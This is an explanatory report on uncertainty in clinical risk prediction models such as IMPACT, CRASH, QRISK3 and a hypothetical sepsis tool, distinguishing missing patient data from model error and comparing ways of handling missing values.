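# Uncertainty in clinical risk predictions: telling missing patient data apart from model error, and communicating both

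## What a predicted risk says about a patient

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns values recorded about a patient into a probability of a health outcome. The outcome may already be present, such as a malignant ovarian tumour, or may occur later, such as death within six months of a head injury. Researchers publish thousands of these models each year, according to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025). Doctors use some of them in ordinary care. In the UK, for example, family doctors use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease when they consider prescribing statins.

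Most tools show only that one probability. It can be uncertain because values for this patient are missing, old or too few, but even with complete data, the model itself may be wrong. A doctor can often get a missing value the same day by ordering a test, but can't correct the model at the bedside.

### From recorded values to a probability

A model's predictors are the recorded values it uses as inputs. *Progression to the mean* (2026), a statistical paper on building such models, treats a prediction model as a deterministic function, meaning that the same predictors always give the same probability. Uncertainty about a predicted risk therefore comes from the inputs and from how well the model fits the world.

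A long-established type is the logistic model. Its developers give each predictor a weight, multiply each of the patient's values by its weight, and add up the results together with a constant. The sum, here called L, can be any number, so a second step squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

L = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The x's are the patient's values, the b's are the weights (b₀ is the constant), and e is about 2.718. The risk is 50% when L is 0, about 12% when L is −2, and about 88% when L is 2. The developers find the weights by fitting the formula to the training data, which are records of past patients whose outcomes they know.

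*Predicting Outcome after Traumatic Brain Injury* (Steyerberg, Mushkudiani and colleagues, 2008) presents IMPACT, a family of logistic models fitted to 8,509 patients with moderate or severe head injuries. The simplest version assigns points for age, the patient's best movement response, and whether the pupils react to light. A 35-year-old gets 1 point for age, 4 for abnormal bending of the limbs and 0 for two reacting pupils, a total of 5. The log of the odds of death within six months (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) is then −2.55 + 0.275 × 5 = −1.175, which corresponds to a risk of about 24%. Each further point multiplies the odds by about 1.3.

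Newer machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, but they still turn predictor values into a probability, so what follows applies to them too.

### The risk belongs to a group

The 24% describes a group of patients like the 35-year-old, and is not a property of him in the way his blood pressure is. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's risk for an individual as the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values. If the IMPACT model is accurate, about 24 of every 100 patients with this man's age, movement response and pupils will die within six months.

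Recording more about him changes the group his risk describes. If he was short of oxygen before admission and a CT scan shows a mass of blood and bleeding over the brain's surface, the extended IMPACT model adds 5 points and his risk rises from 24% to about 40%. If he instead had enough oxygen and a normal scan, he loses 2 points on the score chart reproduced in Medical Data Models' *IMPACT model for 6 month outcome after TBI* (2017), and his risk falls to about 10%. In both cases, 24% was the right figure for the wider group of patients whose scans nobody had yet seen. Adding moderately abnormal glucose and haemoglobin results would barely change the 40%.

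Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, traces it to John Venn, who observed in 1866 that any individual belongs to indefinitely many classes. As a medical example, Stern describes a study in which Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models of death in intensive care to the same 11,320 patients. The models performed about equally well overall, and their predictions differed on average by only 1 percentage point. Yet for 19.8% of patients, the two predicted risks differed by more than 20 percentage points. One model used 12 predictors and the other 13, with only three in common.

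Stern concludes that people have no "true" risk for a model to find, and that risk is "in the eye of the beholder". That goes a little far, because a mathematical result described in Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) limits how much forecasters can disagree. If two forecasters use the same information about each person, and each forecaster's probabilities match the observed frequencies in every subgroup which that information can define, their forecasts must converge over a long enough series of people. So choosing the predictors very nearly fixes the risks. Dawid cautions that the result does not determine the figure for any single person and gives no general method for finding the right forecasts. For practical purposes, a patient's risk is a meaningful quantity as long as one can name the predictors behind it.

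### Judging the number

Riley and colleagues suggest that a doctor might explain a five-year risk of death of 0.3 by saying that, of 100 people with the same characteristics, the model would lead us to expect 30 deaths. Nobody can tell this patient whether he will be among the 30. This remaining uncertainty is outcome chance, which would persist even with the best model and full data. Statisticians call it aleatoric uncertainty and contrast it with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more information. The boundary between the two depends on the predictors. Before the 35-year-old's scan, part of what looked like chance was due to something inside his skull that the scan could show. Dawid makes the same point about a coin toss, which might become predictable given enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air.

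Because chance affects each outcome, a single patient can almost never prove a predicted risk wrong. A 20% risk means that 80 in 100 such patients stay well, so one patient who stays well doesn't contradict it. Predictions can only be checked in groups, most directly by calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Calibration*, where a model is well calibrated at 10% if 10 in 100 of the patients given that risk have or develop the event. Höltgen (2026) notes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that we can learn from calibration how many events will occur, but not which ones.

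A useful model must not only be calibrated but also rank patients, giving higher risks to those who will have the outcome than to those who will not. A model that gave every patient the average risk would be calibrated but useless, because it could not rank them. The ability to rank patients is called discrimination and is usually measured by the AUC. Suppose a model gave risks of 60% and 30% to two patients who later died, and 40% and 10% to two who survived. Of the four possible pairs of one death and one survivor, the person who died had the higher risk in three, so the AUC is 0.75. A model that ranks at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Only the ranking counts, so dividing every risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

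Dividing by 100 would, however, ruin any decision that depended on the size of the risk. Many decisions use a threshold, the risk above which guidelines or doctors advise an action such as treatment or referral. The 2024 guidance uses ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often take 10% as the threshold for more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to 9 such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. A threshold t accepts up to (1 − t)/t false alarms for every true case, so 5% allows 19 and 40% allows 1.5. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds across that whole range for the same decision. Statistics cannot settle the choice, because it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

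The 2019 paper gives the example of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which had nearly the same AUC in two million UK patients (0.771 and 0.776). NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so fewer than 20% of the men it gave a 20% risk went on to have an event. At a treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

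All of these checks describe a model's performance across many patients. None of them measures how far to trust the figure for one.

### CRASH shows an interval and IMPACT does not

CRASH is the other well-known calculator for head injury. In *Predicting outcome after traumatic brain injury*, MRC CRASH Trial Collaborators (2008) built its models from data on 10,008 adults in a drug trial, with separate versions for high-income countries and low- and middle-income countries. The calculator's web page, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), says the predictions are based on the average outcome in patients of this kind.

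Riley and colleagues entered a hypothetical 54-year-old into the CRASH model, which gave a risk of death or severe disability at six months of 0.59, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 0.477 to 0.693. The interval describes how much the 0.59 might have differed if the developers had drawn another sample of the same size from the same population, since they would have arrived at slightly different weights. It does not describe what might happen to the patient, who will either have the bad outcome or not. Here every value in the interval is a high risk. If the interval had run from 0.081 to 0.891, a doctor could reasonably doubt whether the model was useful for this patient.

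The IMPACT web tool gives a single number with no interval, although Steyerberg and colleagues drew 95% confidence bands around their risk curves in the original paper. Leaving out the interval can mislead, because a predicted risk of 59% looks equally certain for a typical patient and for one unlike almost anyone in the training data.

An interval can also mislead by leaving out sources of uncertainty. The CRASH interval accounts for the limited size of the training sample, but not for the differences between today's patients and those in the original trial. *Performance of the IMPACT and CRASH prognostic models for traumatic brain injury* (Yue, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested both tools on patients enrolled at 18 US trauma centres between 2014 and 2018. CRASH ranked these patients well by their risk of death or severe disability (AUC 0.88), but it overestimated that risk. If the error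 is treated as a simple shift in L, the 54-year-old's risk in those hospitals would fall from 0.59 to roughly 0.44, which is below the interval. The choice of tool also affects the prediction. In *Comparison of two prognostic calculators predicting functional independence* (Ravi, Moosa and colleagues, 2026), IMPACT's risks for 79 New Zealanders who had survived a severe head injury averaged about 10 points below those of CRASH.

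Neither tool's display addresses gaps in the patient's own record. The IMPACT chart accepts one gap, in the movement response, which scores 3 points on a scale from 0 to 6 when it is "untestable/missing". Without that observation, the 35-year-old with reacting pupils gets a risk of death of about 19%, which looks the same as a risk calculated from a complete record. The same formula would have given between 9% and 35%, depending on what an examination would have found.

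In *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Moderate–Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, Muehlschlegel, Rajajee and colleagues (2024) rate both tools "moderately reliable" and recommend that intensive care doctors describe their output as an estimate subject to considerable uncertainty. That is fair advice, but the warning is the same for every patient even though the reasons for doubt differ between patients.

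### Two patients at 20%

A hypothetical emergency department uses a tool that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The department starts treatment when the estimate reaches 15%. The tool gives two patients, a man and a woman, the same estimate of 20%.

The man's record lacks a lactate result, a blood test that is one of the tool's most important predictors, and the software has filled the gap with an estimate. Suppose that three in four men with his other values have normal lactate and a risk of 10%, while one in four has raised lactate and a risk of 50%. The average is 20%, which is correct for these men as a group, but none of them has a risk of 20% once lactate is measured. A blood test will show, probably within the hour, whether his risk is well below the treatment threshold or far above it. The right next step is to take the sample, and to start treatment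 before the result only if he looks too ill to wait.

The woman's record is complete and recent, but she has a rare combination of illnesses, and the training data contain only a handful of people like her. Riley and colleagues note that risk estimates are less certain for such patients. With a slightly different training sample, the same developers might have built a model that gave her 6% or 45%. Repeating her blood tests will produce the same 20%, because the missing information is about other people, and the developers would need months or years to collect it. Her doctor does better to give the 20% little weight, rely on the examination and a senior colleague's opinion, and watch her closely. A test that the model does not use may well help the doctor decide, but it will not make the 20% more reliable.

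Confusing the two cases could lead to a mistake with either patient. A doctor who distrusted algorithms in general would dismiss the man's 20%, even though a cheap test could remove most of the doubt. For the woman, ordering one more test out of habit would take time and leave her figure just as uncertain. With an interval like the one CRASH displays, the doctor still could not tell which case is which. Hers would probably be wide, but his could be narrow, because the calculation would treat his filled-in lactate as a measured value.

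## Sorting the sources of uncertainty by what would reduce them

The man without a lactate result and the woman with the rare combination of illnesses both have a predicted risk of 20%. A blood test would reduce the uncertainty about his risk, while reducing the uncertainty about hers would take records from other patients like her. Barreñada and colleagues sort the uncertainty in a predicted risk by its source, and their framework describes her situation well but has no obvious place for his.

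### Three ways for a model to be wrong

Barreñada and colleagues separate chance in the outcome from epistemic uncertainty, which they define as lack of knowledge about the best possible model. They split epistemic uncertainty into three parts.

Estimation uncertainty comes from the limited training sample, and is the only part that the CRASH interval covers. It shrinks as developers add records.

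Modelling-choice uncertainty comes from decisions developers make that the data do not settle, such as whether to use regression or decision trees and which predictors to include. Barreñada and colleagues use "model uncertainty" for this part alone, whereas this report uses it for all three parts. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a survey that many later papers build on, also use "model uncertainty" for the choice of model type, but they call estimation uncertainty "approximation uncertainty".

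Applicability uncertainty comes from using a model where measurements or patients differ from those in the training data. Hospitals define delirium in different ways, and laboratories measure the same substance with different kits. Patients also differ between places and change over time. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven models trained to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Their AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.94 on new participants from the same research study, but between 0.69 and 0.72 in another study, which recruited more people who were still healthy.

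Developers' knowledge and habits affect all three parts. Barreñada and colleagues cite systematic reviews in which developers repeatedly used practices that statisticians discourage, such as cutting a continuous predictor into two groups or discarding every incomplete record. More training data will not correct these practices. In the group's experiment with 59,400 models, larger samples greatly reduced estimation uncertainty but barely reduced the rest.

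### Where a value missing today belongs

Barreñada and colleagues list missing data under applicability uncertainty, as something that varies between datasets. In their ovarian tumour data, CA125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer, was missing for 18% of the patients in Malmö, 31% in Leuven and 53% in Rome. Developers must decide whether to discard such records or fill in the missing values, and a model that suits Malmö's testing practices may give misleading predictions in Rome. These are uncertainties about the model, which developers are responsible for reducing.

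The man's missing lactate is a different problem. His doctor could have the best possible model and still not know whether his risk is 10% or 50%. The framework defines epistemic uncertainty as doubt about the model only, so this doubt is not epistemic. It is hardly chance either, since a laboratory can remove it within the hour. The group's own experiment did not measure this kind of doubt. Of the 100 patients whose risks the researchers compared, 26 had no CA125 result, and a statistical method filled in the value. The researchers could see how the risks changed when they filled in the missing values differently, but not how they would have changed if someone had done the blood test.

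The simplest fix is to add patient-data uncertainty to the framework as a fourth part of epistemic uncertainty. It fits the wider meaning of the term because more information could reduce it, though the information needed is about the patient.

A formula in Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, shows how such a gap hides inside what looks like chance. Write x for the patient's recorded values, Z for the missing one, and Y for the outcome (1 for sepsis, 0 for no sepsis):

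Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, Z)] + E[(risk given x and Z − risk given x)²]

Var is the variance, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome with risk p, it equals p(1 − p), which is 0 when the outcome is certain and highest, at 0.25, when the risk is 50%. E is the average over the possible values of Z. The left side is the unpredictability before the test. The right side divides it into the average unpredictability remaining after the test and the spread of the possible risks after the test.

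For the man, the left side is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If his lactate is normal, the variance will be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and if it is raised, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A normal result is three times as likely as a raised one, so the average is 0.13. The remaining 0.03 comes from the missing value. On average, the test will therefore remove less than a fifth of the unpredictability about whether he has sepsis, but it will settle whether his risk is 10% or 50%, which decides his treatment.

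### Two meanings of "sparse data"

"Sparse data" can mean that the patient's own record has few values, or that the training data contain few patients like this one. Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, interviewed five cardiac critical care clinicians at a children's hospital. In their study, "data sparsity" meant gaps in the data collected from the patient, which is patient-data uncertainty. A statistician who called the data sparse for the woman at 20%, whose own record is full, would mean that few training patients resemble her. That sparsity is part of model uncertainty.

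Confusing missing patient data with model error leads to the wrong remedy, since more bedside monitoring does not add patients to a training set. Collecting more about each patient can even make the training data sparser. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two groups of cases that overlap when plotted by a single feature. Adding a second feature separates the groups, which makes the outcome less random, but it also spreads the same cases over a larger space with more empty regions, which increases model uncertainty. If developers have 10,000 records and ten yes-or-no predictors that each split the patients evenly, they have only about ten records on average for each combination of answers.

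A logistic model handles this by assuming that each predictor has the same weight whatever the others are, so its prediction for the woman can draw on patients who share only some of her illnesses. Predictions for rare combinations depend most on that assumption, and those are the cases where the developers have the least evidence that it holds.

### A working test

Any doubt about a predicted risk can be sorted according to what would reduce it, who could do that, and how soon. The times in the table are rough and vary between hospitals.

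| Source | What would reduce it | Who could do it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-data uncertainty: a value is missing or out of date | Measuring it, or measuring it again | The staff treating the patient | Minutes to hours, or days for some scans |
| Patient-data uncertainty: too few measurements | Continued monitoring, or earlier records from elsewhere | The staff treating the patient | Hours to days |
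| Estimation uncertainty | More training records, above all of similar patients | The developers | Months to years |
| Modelling-choice uncertainty | Comparing different kinds of model, and better evidence on which predictors matter | The developers and other researchers | Months to years, and never completely |
| Applicability uncertainty: measurements differ | Shared definitions and methods, or adjusting the model to local ones | The hospital, its laboratory and the developers | Weeks to years |
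| Applicability uncertainty: patients differ | Checking the model on local patients and updating it | The hospital and the developers | Months, and again as patients change |
| Outcome chance | Nothing, with the present predictors | Researchers, if they find a new predictor | Years, if ever |

Treating staff can improve the risk estimate itself only in the cases covered by the first two rows, so a tool that identifies those cases can direct their effort. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*, tried this with people who had chest CT scans to screen for lung cancer. The same scans show coronary artery calcium, which helps to predict death from cardiovascular disease, but a radiologist has to look for it. For each person, the software calculated a 90% interval for ten-year risk as if the CT findings were unknown. It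 flagged the scan for a reading only if the interval crossed the 5% threshold.

Among 15,727 participants, this took 55% fewer readings than reading the scans of everyone a standard calculator put at intermediate risk. Decisions were also slightly better, equivalent to correctly identifying about one more person per 1,000. The scans already existed, so the saving was in radiologists' time. Using a rule to decide who should have a scan could save more, but the delay and radiation would also have to be taken into account.

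### Hard cases

**A fallen monitor lead.** Harrigan and colleagues asked about a model that estimates a child's risk of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes from heart rate, breathing, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. When a lead falls off, the model is missing patient data, and this uncertainty is among the easiest to reduce because a nurse can reattach the lead within a minute. But staff may not notice that the lead is off if the software carries the last good reading forward and keeps showing a plausible risk.

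When a patient has been monitored for only an hour, more readings will take time, though records from the ambulance or the previous ward may help. If the developers trained the model on patients with a full day of readings, there is also applicability uncertainty, because the training data included no record this short. Waiting reduces both kinds of uncertainty, but *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data* (2026), which tests its method on heart surgery patients, warns that vital signs and laboratory results may change while doctors wait for another value. Some of the earlier tests may need repeating by the time the missing result arrives.

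When **a test was never ordered**, the remedy is to order it, if the hospital can do it and some plausible result would change the decision. Some missing tests matter far more than others, so Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues raise the stated uncertainty of an Alzheimer's prediction in proportion to how important the missing kind of information is, such as a brain scan or a genetic test. The absence of a test can also be informative, because a doctor may have seen no reason to order it.

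**A faulty measurement.** A wrong value is worse than a missing one because the record appears complete. A blood sample that stands too long before analysis can give a falsely high lactate, which would raise the man's predicted risk from 10% to 50%. A fresh sample corrects this unless the hospital's analyser reads high for everyone, in which case the problem is one of applicability. Gruber and colleagues explain that when a predictor in the training data contains errors, a model shifts part of its effect onto related predictors. A model trained on unreliable lactate readings would therefore tend to give lactate too little weight, even in a hospital that measures it well.

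**A rare combination of values.** Staff should first check that the combination is real, since a typing error can make an ordinary patient look unique. If it is real, the doubt is model uncertainty, and more records of the usual kind will do little to reduce it. Suppose 1 patient in 10,000 has the woman's combination of illnesses. Another 1,000 records from the same hospitals would have a 90% chance of including nobody like her. The developers would do better to seek records from a specialist centre that treats many such patients.

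Some uncertainty comes from predictors that no hospital records. Three of the five clinicians whom Harrigan and colleagues interviewed relied on a "gut feeling" that took in the patient's colour and sweating as well as test results. A doctor can see these in seconds and change their opinion, but the model has no input for them, so the displayed risk stays the same. Whatever they reveal about the outcome counts as chance for that model until hospitals start recording them and developers refit it. After that, a patient with no entry for sweating would have patient-data uncertainty.

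### The dispute over chance and ignorance

When a hospital adds a field to a form, some uncertainty that had counted as chance (aleatoric) can start to count as ignorance (epistemic). Machine learning researchers have argued about this for several years, and some doubt that the distinction is sound.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the usual definition of aleatoric uncertainty as the part that no further information can reduce. They compare a coin toss with asking someone who knows no Swahili whether "kichwa" means head or tail. Both have even odds, but a dictionary settles the second. They concede that what counts as reducible becomes blurry if one may add new features, because two classes that overlap on one feature may separate completely on two. Gruber and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty can be told apart only relative to a given model and its data. According to *The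 frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), the boundary depends on how much detail the analyst chooses to model, rather than being fixed by nature. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for measuring both kinds, also acknowledges that extra features can reduce "irreducible" uncertainty.

This objection doesn't prevent clinical use of the distinction, because the boundary, though a convention, is clear once someone has listed the predictors. The sepsis tool's list includes lactate but not sweating, so a missing lactate counts as ignorance, and whatever sweating would reveal counts as chance.

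The other half of the definition, that epistemic uncertainty is the part more data will remove, has a harder problem. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that it can fail. Suppose all the training records come from group A, where outcomes are fair coin tosses, and the task is to predict the outcome for a member of group B. Everyone in group B has the same outcome, which a single hidden toss has already decided. The uncertainty is plainly ignorance, since one record from group B would remove it, yet more data of the same kind as the training records, even a million more from group A, would not reduce it.

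Young therefore divides uncertainty into chance, ignorance that more of the same data would reduce, and ignorance that only data from elsewhere would reduce. The last two correspond roughly to estimation and applicability uncertainty. If a vendor promises that a model will improve "with more data", Young's result is a good reason to ask where those data will come from.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that influential papers use each of the two terms for several quantities. An example in *Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, is easy to adapt to the clinic. Suppose the evidence has ruled out all but two models, and one gives the woman a risk of 0% and the other 100%. Her epistemic uncertainty is as large as it can be if it is measured by how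 much the remaining models disagree, but small if it is measured by how many models remain.

*Position* (2026) cites experiments in which measures of aleatoric uncertainty spotted inputs unlike the training data better than measures of epistemic uncertainty did, the opposite of what most researchers expect. So a hospital can't assume that a figure labelled "epistemic" will flag a patient like the woman.

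A test can also increase uncertainty. *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. Before any test, a doctor can be almost sure that a patient does not have it, but after a worrying result the chances may be nearly even. Likewise, if the man's lactate is raised, the variance of his outcome will increase from 0.16 to 0.25, even though the test will not have left his doctor worse informed.

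Bickford Smith and colleagues avoid this by measuring uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action. The department treats at 15%, which implies that missing one case of sepsis is about as bad as 5.7 unnecessary treatments. Without lactate results, the best policy for 100 men like this one is to treat them all, 80 of them unnecessarily. With the results, the doctors treat only the 25 men with raised lactate, 12.5 of them unnecessarily on average. Among the other 75, they miss 7.5 cases of sepsis, which count as 42.5 unnecessary treatments. The total loss, measured in unnecessary treatments, falls from 80 to 55. For an individual man, either result lowers the expected loss, even the raised one that made his outcome harder to predict.

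This measure suits patient-data uncertainty because a test scores well on it only by improving decisions. It is less useful for the woman because the expected loss depends on the model's own probabilities. If her 20% should have been 6%, the loss calculated from it will be wrong too. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the best action under a set of beliefs may be a poor one if those beliefs do not match reality.

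The words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are therefore a poor guide on their own. The questions in the table are still useful despite the dispute, because answering them means naming a person, a source of data and a length of time instead of calling the uncertainty "reducible".

### A wider taxonomy from medicine

Han, Klein and Arora proposed a taxonomy of uncertainty in medicine in 2011. *Navigating the uncertainty*, a paper on vaccine hesitancy, summarises its three sources of uncertainty as probability, complexity and ambiguity. Probability corresponds to outcome chance. Complexity means that the information is hard to take in, for example because many causes interact. Ambiguity means that information is inadequate, unreliable or conflicting. It covers both the man's missing lactate and the woman's thin training data, so a doctor who used only these categories would still not know whether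 to send for a blood test.

The taxonomy's strength is its breadth. It also sorts uncertainty by subject, and covers practical and personal questions as well as scientific ones such as a diagnosis. Measuring lactate or improving the model would not reduce a patient's uncertainty about who would look after her children if she had to stay in hospital.

Pomare and colleagues later compared the taxonomy with 94 articles on uncertainty among healthcare workers. They added uncertainty about the health system and about ethics, and argued that the different kinds usually occur together. The man's missing result could be an example, because if the laboratory closes overnight, the gap in his record is also a problem with how the hospital runs, and his doctor will have to decide on treatment before the result is available.

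## Finding out how much a missing patient value matters

When the laboratory closes overnight and the man's doctor has to decide without a lactate result, the screen will probably still show a risk, because most software substitutes something for the missing value. Missing values are common. Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, studied 3,970 emergency patients with acute heart failure at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff were preparing to use a 13-predictor model called STRATIFY to find those who could safely go home. Of these patients, 36.1% lacked at least one of the 13 values. In *Predictive Performance of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS) II*, 23.4% of 1,034 intensive care patients lacked a value needed for SOFA, a widely used score of how badly the organs are failing.

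How much a missing patient value matters depends partly on what the software substitutes for it and partly on whether any plausible value would have changed the decision.

### What the software puts in the gap

The crudest method is to assume that the missing value is normal, which is common with intensive care severity scores. SOFA scores each of six organ systems from 0 (normal function) to 4. *Epidemiology of sepsis and septic shock in intensive care units* scored any missing element as zero. *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis* did the same for people with this dangerous complication of diabetes.

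A missing value can lower the total but never raise it. Only 63.4% of the diabetic patients had a result for bilirubin, which SOFA uses to judge the liver, and the researchers warn that their scores probably understate how ill these patients were. In the sepsis study, so few elements were missing that the researchers expected little effect. A total of 6 can come from six measurements or four, so the score alone doesn't show whether any values were missing.

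The public web version of QRISK3, the UK cardiovascular risk calculator, lets users leave the cholesterol ratio, blood pressure, height and weight blank if they don't know them. According to *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025), the calculator in use replaces a missing value with the mean or the most common category. The result is an ordinary percentage, which the web page describes as the average risk of people with the same risk factors as those entered.

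That description is slightly inaccurate for someone who left cholesterol blank. The formula gives the risk of a person with average cholesterol, whereas people who share the entered factors have a range of cholesterol values. At low and moderate risks the curve steepens as it rises, so the people with high values raise the group's average risk by more than those with low values reduce it. A population average also doesn't reflect what the rest of the person's record suggests about the missing value. Lai and colleagues simulated clinic visits at which all five of their model's chest CT measurements were missing. The model predicted 81 cardiovascular events for every 100 that occurred when population averages filled the gaps, and 96 when the missing values were estimated from the rest of each person's record.

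QRISK3 products handle missing values differently. According to Full Health Medical's help page, *QRISK3®*, blood pressure and body mass index are optional and the score uses estimates in their place, but the cholesterol ratio is compulsory. Skyline's *QRISK3 Calculator* gives no score until staff have entered all three. A patient with no blood pressure reading could get a risk score at one clinic and be asked for a reading at another.

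Estimating the missing value from the patient's other values, a form of imputation, is usually better. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that predicted nausea after surgery at a hospital in Utrecht. It ran during the operation, when nobody could ask the patient whether they smoked. The team built small models to estimate smoking, previous sickness and the type of operation from the rest of the record. The record system held the type of operation only as free text, so they used the surgical department, such as vascular surgery or gynaecology, to estimate it.

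Filling in a missing value with a model takes more preparation than inserting an average. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *missForestPredict* that the method must work for a single new patient whose outcome is unknown, so developers have to save the filling-in models and supply them with the main one. Many hospitals can't run them. IT teams at several emergency departments confirmed to Sun's group that even the simpler versions would be very hard to build into their record systems, which is why hospitals fall back on averages. Even a good estimate introduces error, because the software then treats it as a measurement.

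The method used to handle the missing lactate result could decide whether the man is treated. Suppose that the sepsis tool records lactate only as normal or raised, and that one in ten of the department's patients has raised lactate. Assuming a normal result gives him a risk of 10%. Inserting the department's average gives 12%, and inserting the average for men with his other values gives 16%. Calculating his risk for each possible result and then averaging the risks gives 20%. The department treats at 15%, so he would be treated under the last two methods but not the first two.

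Another approach is to switch to a smaller model that doesn't use the missing predictor. *Missing data and prediction* (Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume, 2018) describes a version in which developers fit a separate "pattern submodel" for each combination of present and missing values, using only the patients with that combination. Thirteen predictors allow 8,192 combinations. Few occur in practice, but some that do have too few patients for a reliable fit.

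Sun and colleagues avoided this difficulty by adjusting STRATIFY's published weights so that the remaining predictors take over part of the missing one's effect. Nine predictors could be missing, and they built 129 smaller models to cover every combination of up to three missing at once. They kept the 80 that identified low-risk patients at least as reliably as the full model. They also required that a patient who could be given a risk estimate could still be given one as more results arrived. This produced estimates for 864 of the 1,434 patients with missing values. The smaller models had little accuracy to lose, because the full model's AUC was only 0.62 in these patients.

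A smaller model gives a risk for a wider group of patients, as the simplest IMPACT model does before the scan. That risk can be correct for the group. It looks complete because the smaller model has every input it needs, and a doctor who sees 8% cannot tell which of the 81 models produced it.

The other 570 Vanderbilt patients would get no risk estimate. Refusing is the only one of these responses that nobody could mistake for a complete prediction. But if STRATIFY refused whenever any value was missing, more than a third of patients would get no estimate, and those patients may differ from the rest in important ways.

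### When the gap is itself information

Patients with gaps differ from others because staff rarely order tests at random. A value is "missing completely at random" if the gap is unrelated to the patient, for example because a sample tube broke. Statisticians use the confusing name "missing at random" when the gap depends only on other things in the record, for example because a department measures lactate in everyone over 65. A value is "missing not at random" if the gap depends on something the record doesn't contain, such as the true value itself or a doctor's impression that the patient looked well. This last kind of gap is the strongest form of informative missingness because it provides information about the patient that no other entry does.

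For example, *Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality* scored the liver component as 0 in patients with no bilirubin result. The reasoning was that intensive care doctors normally measure bilirubin when they suspect liver trouble, so a patient without a result probably has a normal one. The study made no such assumption about the other five components, and excluded patients who lacked any of them. Assuming a normal value is reasonable when there is a reason like this, and the reason has to hold for each test separately.

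Patients with complete records can be at higher risk than others. In *Predictive value of individual Sequential Organ Failure Assessment sub-scores for mortality*, more than 25% of the cardiac intensive care patients who had results for all six components died in hospital. The score ranked these patients less well than it had ranked unselected patients in an earlier study by the same group, where its AUC was 0.83. Presumably staff measure everything in the patients who worry them most, and a group made up only of very sick people is harder to rank.

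The same habits could change the man's 20% risk. Suppose the software's estimate that one in four men like him has raised lactate comes from men who were tested, and staff mostly test men who look ill. If only one in ten untested men has raised lactate, the average risk for men like him is 14%, which is below the treatment threshold.

The simplest way for developers to let a model use the fact that a value is missing is to add a predictor that records it. Pattern submodels use this information automatically, because the model for patients without lactate is fitted only to those patients. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume contrast this with fitting a model without lactate to all patients, which is safe only if whether lactate is missing is unrelated to the patients. They prove that if each submodel has the smallest possible expected error for its own patients, the whole set has the smallest expected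 error overall. The proof does not cover the AUC, which compares patients across different submodels.

In simulations and a reanalysis of 9,105 patients from the SUPPORT study, the submodels generally predicted better than models that filled in missing values with averages, zeros or multiple imputation. The size of the advantage depended heavily on why values were missing and how much the missing predictors mattered. When missingness depended only on recorded values, multiple imputation could do about as well.

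The weakness of this approach is that the model learns the staff's habits as well as the patients' condition, and those habits can change, sometimes because of the model itself. Tsvetanova and colleagues describe how publishing a model might lead hospitals to make more effort to collect a predictor they used to neglect. If a sepsis tool persuades doctors to measure lactate in nearly everyone, a missing lactate will no longer suggest that the patient looked well, and may only mean that the department was busy. The tool's risks for untested patients would then be too low, a form of applicability uncertainty that nobody would notice from a patient's record.

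### The same method from development to the bedside

A second mismatch can arise when the finished tool handles missing values differently from the way developers handled them in their research data. Suppose developers fit a model to complete records, and the model gives lactate a large weight. At the bedside, the software inserts the average lactate for every patient without a result. Lactate no longer distinguishes these patients from one another, so related predictors such as blood pressure should count for more, but their weights don't change.

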